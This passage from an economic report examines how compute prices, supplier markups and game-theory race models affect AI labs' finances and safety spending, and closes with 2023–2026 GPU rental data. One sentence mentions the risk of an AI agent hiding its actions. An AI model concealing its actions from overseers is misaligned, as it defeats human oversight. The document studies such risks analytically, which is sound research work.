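| One company | $60 | 40 | – | – | – | $1,600 |
| Chip maker and lab | $80 | 20 | $800 | – | $400 | $1,200 |
| Chip maker, cloud provider and lab | $90 | 10 | $400 | $200 | $100 | $700 |

Total profit falls because each seller ignores the sales that the others lose because of its markup. If competition forced the chip maker in the second row to sell at its cost of $20, the lab would use twice as much compute, but its compute bill would fall from $1,200 to $800 and its profit would rise from $400 to $1,600.

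The example exaggerates what labs can gain because the lab in it has no competitors, whereas real labs would have to pass some of the saving on to customers. Successive markups also do less harm in a shortage, when the number of chips is fixed and a higher markup mostly moves money from one company to another.

### How suppliers capture a lab's gains

A powerful supplier can raise its price when a lab does well. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, while no model provider has even a fifth of frontier model usage. If a better model made every customer in the example willing to pay $40 more, the chip maker's most profitable price to the lab would rise from $60 to $80. Total profits would rise by $1,500, of which the chip maker would get $1,000.

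A lab can avoid a chip supplier's markup by making its own chips or merging with a company that does. According to *AI monopolies* in Economic Policy, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expect AI companies to have growing incentives to combine with their suppliers, and worry that this will concentrate the market. A merger would spare the lab one markup, but its rivals might then depend on a competitor for chips.

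Supplier investment is a weaker remedy. A supplier that owns part of a lab shares the loss when it overcharges the lab, but a small stake makes little difference. If the chip maker in the example owns 12% of the lab, the limit Amazon has set on its stake in Anthropic, its most profitable price drops only from $60 to $57.45. The lab's profit rises from $400 to $453, of which the other owners receive $398, slightly less than before. They are better off only if the supplier paid enough for its shares.

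Suppliers can also take a share of revenue. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which charged about 16% of those sales. OpenAI pays Microsoft part of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. A lab that gives up 16% of each sale has to sell $1.19 of services to pay each dollar of its other bills. Cheaper chips would leave that fee unchanged, but the fee shrinks when sales fall, so it puts less pressure on a struggling lab than a fixed rent does.

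### Four routes to cheaper compute

Compute could become cheaper because of rival chips, oversupply, public subsidies or more efficient algorithms. The cause affects who gets the savings and how many new labs enter the market.

A rival chip that anyone can buy helps every lab whose engineers can adapt their software to it. It also helps the other labs if Nvidia responds by cutting its prices. Newcomers benefit too, so some would enter the market. A chip that a lab designs for its own use, as OpenAI is doing with Broadcom, mainly helps that lab. It doesn't make it easier for new labs to enter, and it puts competing labs under more pressure.

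A compute glut most helps labs without long contracts, including newcomers. A cloud provider with idle machines gains from any rent above its running costs. Electricity costs only about 20 cents per accelerator-hour, so rents could fall far before providers switched machines off. Labs with fixed contracts would keep paying the old price while competitors with lower compute costs appeared. If the glut came from weak demand for AI, their revenue would also fall.

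Lenders might also pull back in a glut. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports Morgan Stanley's warning that up to $300 billion of bonds financing smaller cloud companies could be at risk if token prices fall. A lab that relies on these companies to build its data centers could then need to use more of its own cash just as its revenue weakened.

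How much a public subsidy helps labs depends on whether suppliers can produce more chips. If the government paid labs $1 toward every accelerator-hour and the number of chips stayed fixed, labs would bid the price up from $4 to $5 and suppliers would receive the whole subsidy. If supply could expand, labs would keep part of it. A subsidy for universities and small companies would encourage new entrants, though probably well behind the frontier. A government could also require safety testing in return for the subsidy, which no other way of making compute cheaper allows so directly.

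Better algorithms have lowered costs faster than better chips have. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the main phase of training has fallen about threefold a year. If a lab keeps a discovery secret, only that lab gains, but competitors and newcomers can use published methods, such as those that let the Chinese company DeepSeek match comparable models with about a tenth of the training compute. Some techniques mostly help followers. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to copy a larger one.

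Better algorithms also immediately help labs that have fixed compute contracts. These labs pay the same bills but can serve more customers with the same machines. They would still lose revenue if those algorithms also helped enough new labs enter the market.

### When pressure eases and when it worsens

The effect of a fall in compute prices on a particular lab depends on these conditions:

| Condition | Pressure eases if | Pressure worsens if |
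|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | The lab buys little more and keeps the saving | Its research bill grows faster than its revenue |
| Contracts | It pays market rates or can renew soon | It pays a fixed high price while rivals pay less |
| Rivals' savings | Rivals keep them as profit | Rivals spend them on research or price cuts |
| Entry | Few newcomers reach the frontier | Newcomers force down the price of AI services |
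| Suppliers | They compete for the lab's business | They raise prices or fees as the lab earns more |
| Cause of the price fall | More supply or better technology | Weak demand for AI |
| Financing | Investors and lenders keep funding the lab | Falling chip prices make them withdraw |

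## Game-theory models: compute prices and safety spending in a race

When compute gets cheaper, a lab must decide how to divide it between making models more capable and making them safer. That choice depends partly on what other labs do, so researchers study it with game theory. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no lab can do better by changing only its own plan.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

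*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

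Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning, rather than losing to an equally safe rival, is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the equilibrium:

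*s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5. The risk of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own skill or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks:

| Skill range (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams | No skills known | Own skill known | All skills known |
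|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A larger skill range makes the race safer because teams gain less by skimping on safety. When the range, *μ*, is 1, dropping every precaution can lift the least skilled team level with the most skilled, but when *μ* is 4 it closes only a quarter of the gap between them.

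Extra teams usually add risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only low-skill teams take risks here, and such a team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Knowledge of rivals' skill has a less certain effect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually less risky when this knowledge is public than when it is private. Rivals who learn that they are far apart in skill compete less, but those who learn that they are close may cut safety drastically.

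The 2013 model does not include a price for compute. Chip prices could still matter by changing the number of teams, since high prices may keep some labs out of the race.

### Adding a price for compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each lab buy as much compute as it likes at a price *r*. The lab uses an amount *X*ₚ for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, which produce:

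performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. If α is 0.5, a lab needs four times the safety compute to double its safety. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder more capable systems are to make safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the lab spends more on safety. A negative θ would mean that more capable systems are easier to make safe.

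Safety here means the odds against a lab causing a disaster. If *s* is 9, the odds are nine to one, so the lab has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the race. If two labs each have an *s* of 9, the chance σ that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

A lab's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance of all labs. The winner gets a prize worth 1. A disaster destroys the prize and costs every lab *d*, so a lab's expected payoff is:

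σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer. The program starts from a guess at each lab's plan, works out each lab's best reply to the others, and repeats that step until the plans stop changing. Their claims held in tests on many combinations of values, but they have no general proof.

### Whether cheaper compute makes labs safer

Among identical labs, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. If a lab doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). The extra safety compute adds α to the exponent, and the extra performance subtracts θβ. When θβ is larger than α, doubling both kinds of compute makes the lab less safe.

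The paper's abstract describes the condition as performance scaling faster than safety, which is exact only when θ = 1. If capable systems are no harder to make safe than weak ones (θ = 0), a higher price always reduces safety, however fast performance scales. The paper's introduction reverses the condition, but the formula and numerical results support the version above.

For two identical labs, the best plans satisfy:

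*rX*ₛ = ασ(½ + *d*) / (1 + *s*)

*rX*ₚ = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + *d*) / (1 + *s*)]

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1, and a disaster costs each lab half the value of the prize. Each lab starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Solving the equations at lower prices gives the risk that at least one lab causes one:

| Price of compute | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
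| Unchanged | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 30% lower | 18.0% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| 50% lower | 17.2% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 90% lower | 13.5% | 19.0% | 22.6% |

A 30% fall in compute prices, roughly what a drop in Nvidia's margin to 50% might bring, changes the risk in this example by at most one percentage point. The starting values are invented, so the size of the effect is useful mainly for comparison with other changes to the model.

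When compute gets cheaper, the labs in the example buy more of it, so their bills barely change. Halving the price moves each lab's bill from 12.15% to 12.2% of the prize at θ = 0.5, and from 8.1% to 7.9% at θ = 1.5. Their price elasticity of demand is close to 1 because the prize determines how much a lab will spend to win it. Cheaper compute therefore changes safety in this model but relieves almost no financial pressure.

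The share of compute spent on safety does not reliably indicate risk here. At θ = 1.5, halving the price raises that share from 50% to 54%, yet risk rises because the systems have become harder to make safe. At θ = 0.5, the same price cut lowers the share from 33% to 30%, and risk falls.

Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite one hopeful result, that language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as well as models trained to be helpful. That experiment measured models' answers, and θ could be much higher for dangers such as an AI agent hiding its actions.

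### Which lab to help

A large enough discount for a single lab can make a disaster very unlikely. As that lab's compute price approaches zero while its rivals pay full price, the rivals become unable to compete, and the favored lab can then spend its cheap compute on safety. But unless θ is low, a smaller discount increases the risk, because the lab uses it to race harder.

This result depends on the prize being fixed. If the favored lab benefited from higher performance even without a rival, it would keep spending on performance, and the risk might not approach zero. Google's AI lab, which can use its parent company's chips, is perhaps the closest real case. But its rivals can still compete, so the model doesn't show that Google's cost advantage makes the race safer.

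When labs differ, the best choice depends on how they differ and on who can cause a disaster:

| Difference between the labs | Any lab can cause a disaster | Only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from its compute | Help the other lab if θ is low, and the more productive one if θ is high | Help the more productive lab if θ is above −1 |
| One believes safety is much harder to achieve | No general rule | Help the lab that believes it is harder |

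The table compares giving the same discount to one lab or the other, but sometimes neither should get one. In Jensen and colleagues' productivity example, one lab gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and the lab that receives the discount pays half price. At moderately high θ, it is best to give the discount to the more productive lab, because a bigger lead lets it relax. At very high θ, the safest policy is to give no discount.

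Helping a lab that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the careful lab may be unable to offset the added risk. Helping the reckless lab can even be better. It then has less reason to take risks, and the careful lab won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

Suppliers already make such choices when they invest in or lend to labs, though presumably for commercial reasons. Broadcom's loan to Anthropic and Nvidia's investment in OpenAI give those labs a much smaller advantage than the near-free compute that makes disaster unlikely in the model. Anyone defending such deals on safety grounds would need to know θ and how the labs differ.

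### When safer technology or a larger lead doesn't help

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology before they fully understand it. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise by one step in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

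In this model, making the most powerful version safer can increase the overall risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If a full-power deployment has less than a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy at full power throughout. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. Research that lowered the danger from 21% to 16% would lead both states to deploy at full power instead of waiting. Making the most powerful version safer reliably lowers the overall risk only once the states are already deploying at full power and can't become less cautious.

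A larger lead can also be dangerous. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can compete with a version of the technology it understands. A state in between may gamble on a version it barely understands if losing would be very harmful and the gamble has a fair chance of working. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

Cheaper compute for the leading lab could have the same effect on a lab that is behind but still in the race. Cheaper compute for the trailing lab might make it more careful or, if it had given up, lead it to start gambling. The outcome depends on the size of the gap between the labs, so an equal price cut for everyone is easier to analyze than a supplier's deal with one lab.

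*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the desperate laggard. It reports that human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of the game. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward one step at a cost, while an unsafe choice moves it one and a half steps and adds to its risk of a setback if it wins. The players didn't know how many rounds there would be. Only the winner can suffer the setback, so it is more like a damaging product failure than a catastrophe that everyone shares.

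### Impatience and rivalry

None of the models so far includes a lab that needs money by a certain date. The nearest substitute is a discount rate, which measures how much less a lab values money that comes later. A lab with bills due soon behaves as if its discount rate were high.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used a discount rate in a model of labs racing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe along the way, by at least:

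*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. *N* multiplies the discount rate because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds.

With three labs and a discount rate of 3% a year, impatience contributes 0.75% and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If a single rule bound every lab, the total would be 0.25%. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6% risk. Gan took the 75% assumption from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

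A lab under financial pressure might discount future money at 15% a year, the rate Peterson assumed for investors. Impatience would then contribute 3.75%, still only half of the contest's 7.5%. But Gan chose κ to make the labs spend half their compute on research, so the 7.5% doesn't measure rivalry. In an alternative case with a 25% risk of catastrophe, the labs' threshold for delay is only 1.7%. A 15% discount rate would more than explain that race without any contest. So we can't tell from the model whether need for cash or rivalry matters more.

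The size of the prize strongly affects how hard the labs race. When Gan halved κ, so that a head start counted for less, the labs cut research from 50% of their compute to 8%, and the risk fell from 75% to 49%. Winner-take-all models probably exaggerate the race, because real labs can share the market and customers can switch to AI released later. Such models may be more accurate if an early lead in using AI to improve AI becomes permanent.

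Relieving the pressure on one lab would do little in this model. If one lab slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Cheaper compute for every lab could improve or reduce safety, depending on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above a threshold. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can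 put more into both speed and safety. Lower chip prices could therefore improve safety if they did not also bring new labs into the race.

Most of these models leave out product sales made before the race ends. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes them. Two firms earn profits throughout, and a disaster would permanently end those profits. Each firm can race or pause while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The firms may restrain themselves without any agreement, and a lower discount rate makes this more likely because a patient firm puts more weight on the profits it could lose. If the danger is low, they race. Revenue from current products can therefore make firms more cautious, but an urgent need for that revenue makes them less so.

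A lab that sells products also has to decide where extra compute for safety should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from research on stronger models. If a lab devotes 11.5% of its compute to safety, the extra should come from research on stronger models when that research takes more than 64% of the total. Anthropic probably meets that condition, since nearly three quarters of its compute bill goes to uses other than serving paying customers. But those uses include free users and internal use, so research alone could be below 64%.

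### What customers and the law can change

Safety can bring in revenue when customers suffer from unsafe models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might offer bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agencies lose money when this happens, so they will pay the lab more for a safer model. But the lab may still invest too little, because it must share the benefit with its customers. Suppose safety work costs $6 million and saves the agencies $10 million. If the lab can collect only half the saving in higher fees, it loses $1 million by doing the work.

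Customers who care about safety would make the labs in the earlier numerical example safer. Suppose a lab's chance of winning depends on *p* × *s*^0.2 instead of *p* alone, so that doubling the odds against a disaster attracts as much business as a 15% improvement in performance. At θ = 1.5, the risk of disaster at the original price of compute falls from 19.0% to 13.8%. Halving that price raises the risk to 14.6%, a much smaller change. Doubling both kinds of compute makes a system less safe regardless of what customers want.

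Customers can only reward safety they can see. Tsoy considers errors such as toxic answers or bad advice but leaves out catastrophic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug companies rarely race to the bottom because regulators must approve their products, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. AI companies face little of this pressure, partly because customers find it hard to judge how safe a model is. If customers can see a lab's response times and prices but not its safety test results, competition may push the lab to improve only response times and prices.

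A lab may also give too little weight to a catastrophe because it would suffer the harm even if a rival caused it. Suppose a lab is certain that, if it holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. The lab then faces the same harm whether or not it deploys, so its decision depends only on the prize. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision in such a race. Liability could change that by making the company that caused the harm pay for it.

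The right amount of liability may be less than the full harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026) considered a single company deciding whether to release a model now or test it first. If customers gain $2 for every $1 the company earns, the company gets a third of the benefits, so its interests match society's when it pays for a third of any harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would be too cautious.

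Competition brings back the reason to hurry, even when being first only wins a larger share of the market. In the same model, a company that releases early gains customers but might have to withdraw the product. Choi and colleagues found that when testing is accurate, two companies can both release too soon, even though their combined profits would be higher if they waited. When testing is poor, each may instead wait for the other to try its product on the public, so a late release isn't always a sign of caution.

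Regulation can set a minimum level of safety, but a strict rule costs money. Tsoy finds that such rules increase safety investment but can also make the provider leave the market. A testing rule may also fail to slow the race. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that it won't slow them down because it doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise its safety compute from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, but the labs also increase their research from 50% to 75% of compute.

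Labs could also agree among themselves to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists conditions that make this easier. Labs need to trust each other and to see that they would all gain from responsible development and all lose without it. It also helps if a lab loses little by being careful when others aren't, and if the others gain little from taking advantage of it. Fixed compute bills increase the careful lab's loss, because it still has to pay them if it loses customers.

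### Debts and bankruptcy

Labs in these models can always pay for the compute they choose. A real lab may run out of cash, and then a small change in its compute bill can matter far more than in the earlier example.

Suppose a lab has no savings, owes its suppliers $10 billion this quarter and has a future business worth $100 billion. If it releases its new model now, it earns $12 billion but has a 10% chance of an accident that leaves its owners with nothing. If it tests the model for another month, it earns $9 billion this quarter and the chance of an accident falls to 2%. A missed payment means bankruptcy, in which the owners also lose everything. The expected value to the owners is:

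| Situation | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Lab can borrow $1 billion | $91.8 billion | $97.0 billion |
| Lab can't borrow | $91.8 billion | Nothing |
| Lab can't borrow, but compute costs 10% less | $92.7 billion | $98.0 billion |

The lab prefers to test unless doing so would bankrupt it. Either a 10% cut in its compute bill or a $1 billion loan would let it afford testing. The same price cut would not change the decision of a lab with plenty of cash. High supplier margins are therefore most likely to harm safety at a lab that is close to missing a payment and cannot borrow. Anthropic and OpenAI each have about $100 billion or more, so neither is in that position now.

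A lab close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from a disaster. In the earlier example at θ = 1.5, each lab lost half the value of the prize in a disaster. If the labs have so little left that they lose only their chance at the prize, the risk rises from 19.0% to 26.6%. This increase is several times the effect of halving the price of compute. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so heavy debts can make them willing to risk other people's safety even if the lab could pay its next bill.

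Bankruptcy would also remove a competitor, which reduces the risk in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But suppliers could rent the failed lab's machines to its rivals, perhaps cheaply, and a buyer might take over the lab's models and continue the race.

Stafford and colleagues mention the related danger that a state might deploy a risky technology early because it can no longer afford to stay in the race. They expect this to be rare, since states can usually pursue another weapon or source of power. An independent lab has fewer alternatives because it sells only AI.

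## Market data: what followed when compute prices rose and fell

Rental prices for AI accelerators have changed enough since 2023 to allow a rough test of these models. The price of renting an H100 fell by almost half between early 2023 and October 2025, then rose by more than a third in five months. Labs and cloud companies spent more on compute in both periods.

### Rents from 2023 to 2026

The longest public record of H100 prices is in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which reports two kinds. The composite index averages hourly prices across the cloud market, with the most weight on the largest providers. The contract prices come from a survey and cover the middle half of the prices customers pay on one-year commitments. The last column below adds Nvidia's data center revenue for a quarter ending in or soon after each period, as a rough measure of spending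 on accelerators.

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour | Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 | $4.3 billion |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $14.5 billion |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 | $22.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $35.6 billion |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $1.70–2.00 | $41.1 billion |
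| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $51.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $75.2 billion |

The midpoint of the contract range fell 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70, and then rose 38% to $2.35. The composite index did not show the rise because, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, cloud companies rarely change their posted prices for hourly rentals, so they ran out of machines when demand jumped in early 2026. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

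SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and from image and video generation. Memory also became more expensive, and server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, which led some cloud companies to delay new machines. Nvidia's gross margin hardly changed over those months, so it explains very little of the increase. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and so gains from a busy market, but other data also show prices turning upward. Carmen Li, founder of the price-index company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices fell for every chip in 2025 and then rose 15 to 20% from January.

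Rents for newer chips rose much more. Ornn, another index company, tracks rents paid in actual deals. The May figures below come from LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* and TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). The November figures come from Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*.

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Rent per hour | Index |
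|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | B200 | $2.31 | Ornn |
| Mid-April | B200 | $4.95 | Ornn |
| May 25 | H100 | $2.94 | Ornn |
| May 30 | B200 | $6.11 | Ornn |
| November 21 | H100 | $3.10 | Silicon Data |
| November 21 | B200 | $6.94 | Silicon Data |
| November 21 | B300 | $7.59 | Silicon Data |

Rental prices dipped in June. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the B200's rental price would return to its May high, but by autumn it was rising again.

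The big labs avoided most of this increase on capacity they had already reserved. They dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, while the indexes mostly track shorter ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared prices by contract length. The cloud company CoreWeave charged about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts cost $9.7 to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that 100 megawatts holds about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that density, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per chip-hour and the five-year ones $2.30 to $4.45.

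### The slide in late 2026

In late November, SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Anthropic and Google already paid about that much, so the cut mainly helps smaller customers. Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and its B200 index about 9% since early November.

Around December 1, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described excess supply that had built up within weeks. Days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups had rented too much and were quietly looking for others to rent the excess. These startups are now locked into the prices they agreed to earlier. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds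 that one of them earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business.

Anthropic was in a better position with SpaceX because it could leave. It chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants at about $5 per chip per hour. At that price the cluster would cost $2.2 billion a year, roughly 3% of what Anthropic owes suppliers over the year from October. The $5 price is probably not as steep a discount as Parekh's estimate of the H200 market rate, $6.53, implies. That estimate is more than twice Silicon Data's price for the H100, which has the same processor and less memory.

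Both supply and demand contributed to the price slide, and labs would benefit much more from a drop caused by supply. On the supply side, new US rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which frees machines for other customers. Parekh also cites a JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. On the demand side, startups have more servers than they need, and customers' spending on AI is growing more slowly.

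It is too early to call this a glut, because B200 rents were still 48% higher after the November fall than in late August. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) argued in October that the shortage could move from buildings to chips, because builders had 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction. If they are right, rents could rise again once those data centers need chips.

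### Spending rose whether rents fell or rose

Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue rose twelvefold while one-year H100 rents fell 44%, then rose another 47% while rents rose 38%. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* reports revenue of $75.2 billion for the quarter that ended in April, and revenue has since passed $107 billion.

Combined capital investment by the large cloud companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also rose, from about $150 billion in 2023 to roughly $400 billion in 2025. The investor site Parameter reported in the spring that they planned to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. By mid-October, companies had signed $1.3 trillion of data center leases that year, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

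Labs spent more on compute even when rental prices fell. One-year H100 contracts were about a fifth cheaper on average in 2025 than in 2024, yet OpenAI's combined spending on research and on serving customers rose two and a half times. Rental prices rose in 2026, and Anthropic's quarterly compute bill tripled between the first and third quarters.

These data don't give a usable price elasticity. If price alone had driven purchases, the years of falling rents would imply an elasticity of about 5, several times higher than any serious estimate, and the following months would imply that buyers want more chips when chips cost more. The simpler explanation is that demand grew enormously throughout, because better models made each hour of computing worth more and investors gave labs more money to buy it. Rents fell when supply grew even faster than demand, and rose when it didn't.

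A second difficulty is that the H100's rental price fell partly because faster chips had arrived. Labs that moved to Blackwell chips paid more per hour but got much more computing.

To isolate the effect of price, economists would need a change in supply unrelated to labs' demand. The new rule on Chinese access comes close, since the US government imposed it for national security reasons. But it coincides this winter with weaker demand from startups and a large increase in chip production, so the labs' response is hard to attribute to the rule alone.

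### Cheaper tokens despite dearer chips

OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch in March 2023. In August 2025 it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. If token prices had followed one-year H100 rents, the price would have fallen only to about $17. Better algorithms, smaller models, faster chips and competition must account for the rest of the drop.

Between late August and late November 2026, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A lab that paid the market rent and sold tokens at Anthropic's prices would have needed to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep the same margin.

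Such gains may be possible. In an interview reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that the cost of inference at a given quality falls about sixtyfold a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 2.8 every three months, almost enough to offset the squeeze. His figure comes from tests of the best available hardware and software settings, and a lab's existing machines probably improve more slowly.

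Some of the fall in token prices may come from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. Silicon Data's token index dropped from 79 to 65 cents per million tokens in the week to November 21. The index weights each model by use, so this switching lowers it even if no company changes its prices. A lab loses revenue per token in both cases, but only a price cut lowers what it earns from customers who stay with the same model.

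In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge. This is too pessimistic about the cost of serving customers, on which Anthropic spent only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If its prices halved and its cost per token stayed the same, it would spend 30 cents. The losses come from research and free users.

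Phillips' evidence on demand is more worrying for labs. Customers used far more AI as it became cheaper, but their spending grew much more slowly than before. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can do much of the work. This fits the estimates that put customers' short-run elasticity below 1. A lab in a price war may therefore need to find revenue elsewhere even when its computing costs less.

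### Who reached the frontier

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that the best model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, scored 11.9% higher than the tenth best in early 2024 and 5.4% higher a year later. So more developers were coming close to the frontier while compute rental prices were falling.

Low rental prices for compute were probably not the main reason other labs caught up. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, did so by building its own data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which depended more on its owner's wealth than on low rental prices. DeepSeek had also bought its own machines. Other followers could copy published methods and learn from open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remained the top companies.

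Low rents may have helped some new developers start, and new developers later helped to raise rents. SemiAnalysis lists the Chinese open models GLM and Kimi among the causes of the early 2026 shortage, because many companies began renting machines to run them.

Open models put pressure on the leading labs even when they are less capable. Ornn Data (2026), in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, compared eleven open models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest open model of similar ability completes a task for about a fifth of the closed model's price. Ornn may have a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells data to companies that own chips and argues in the paper that open models will keep older chips valuable. But the finding agrees with what Kharazian sees among Ramp's customers.

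### Alternatives to Nvidia

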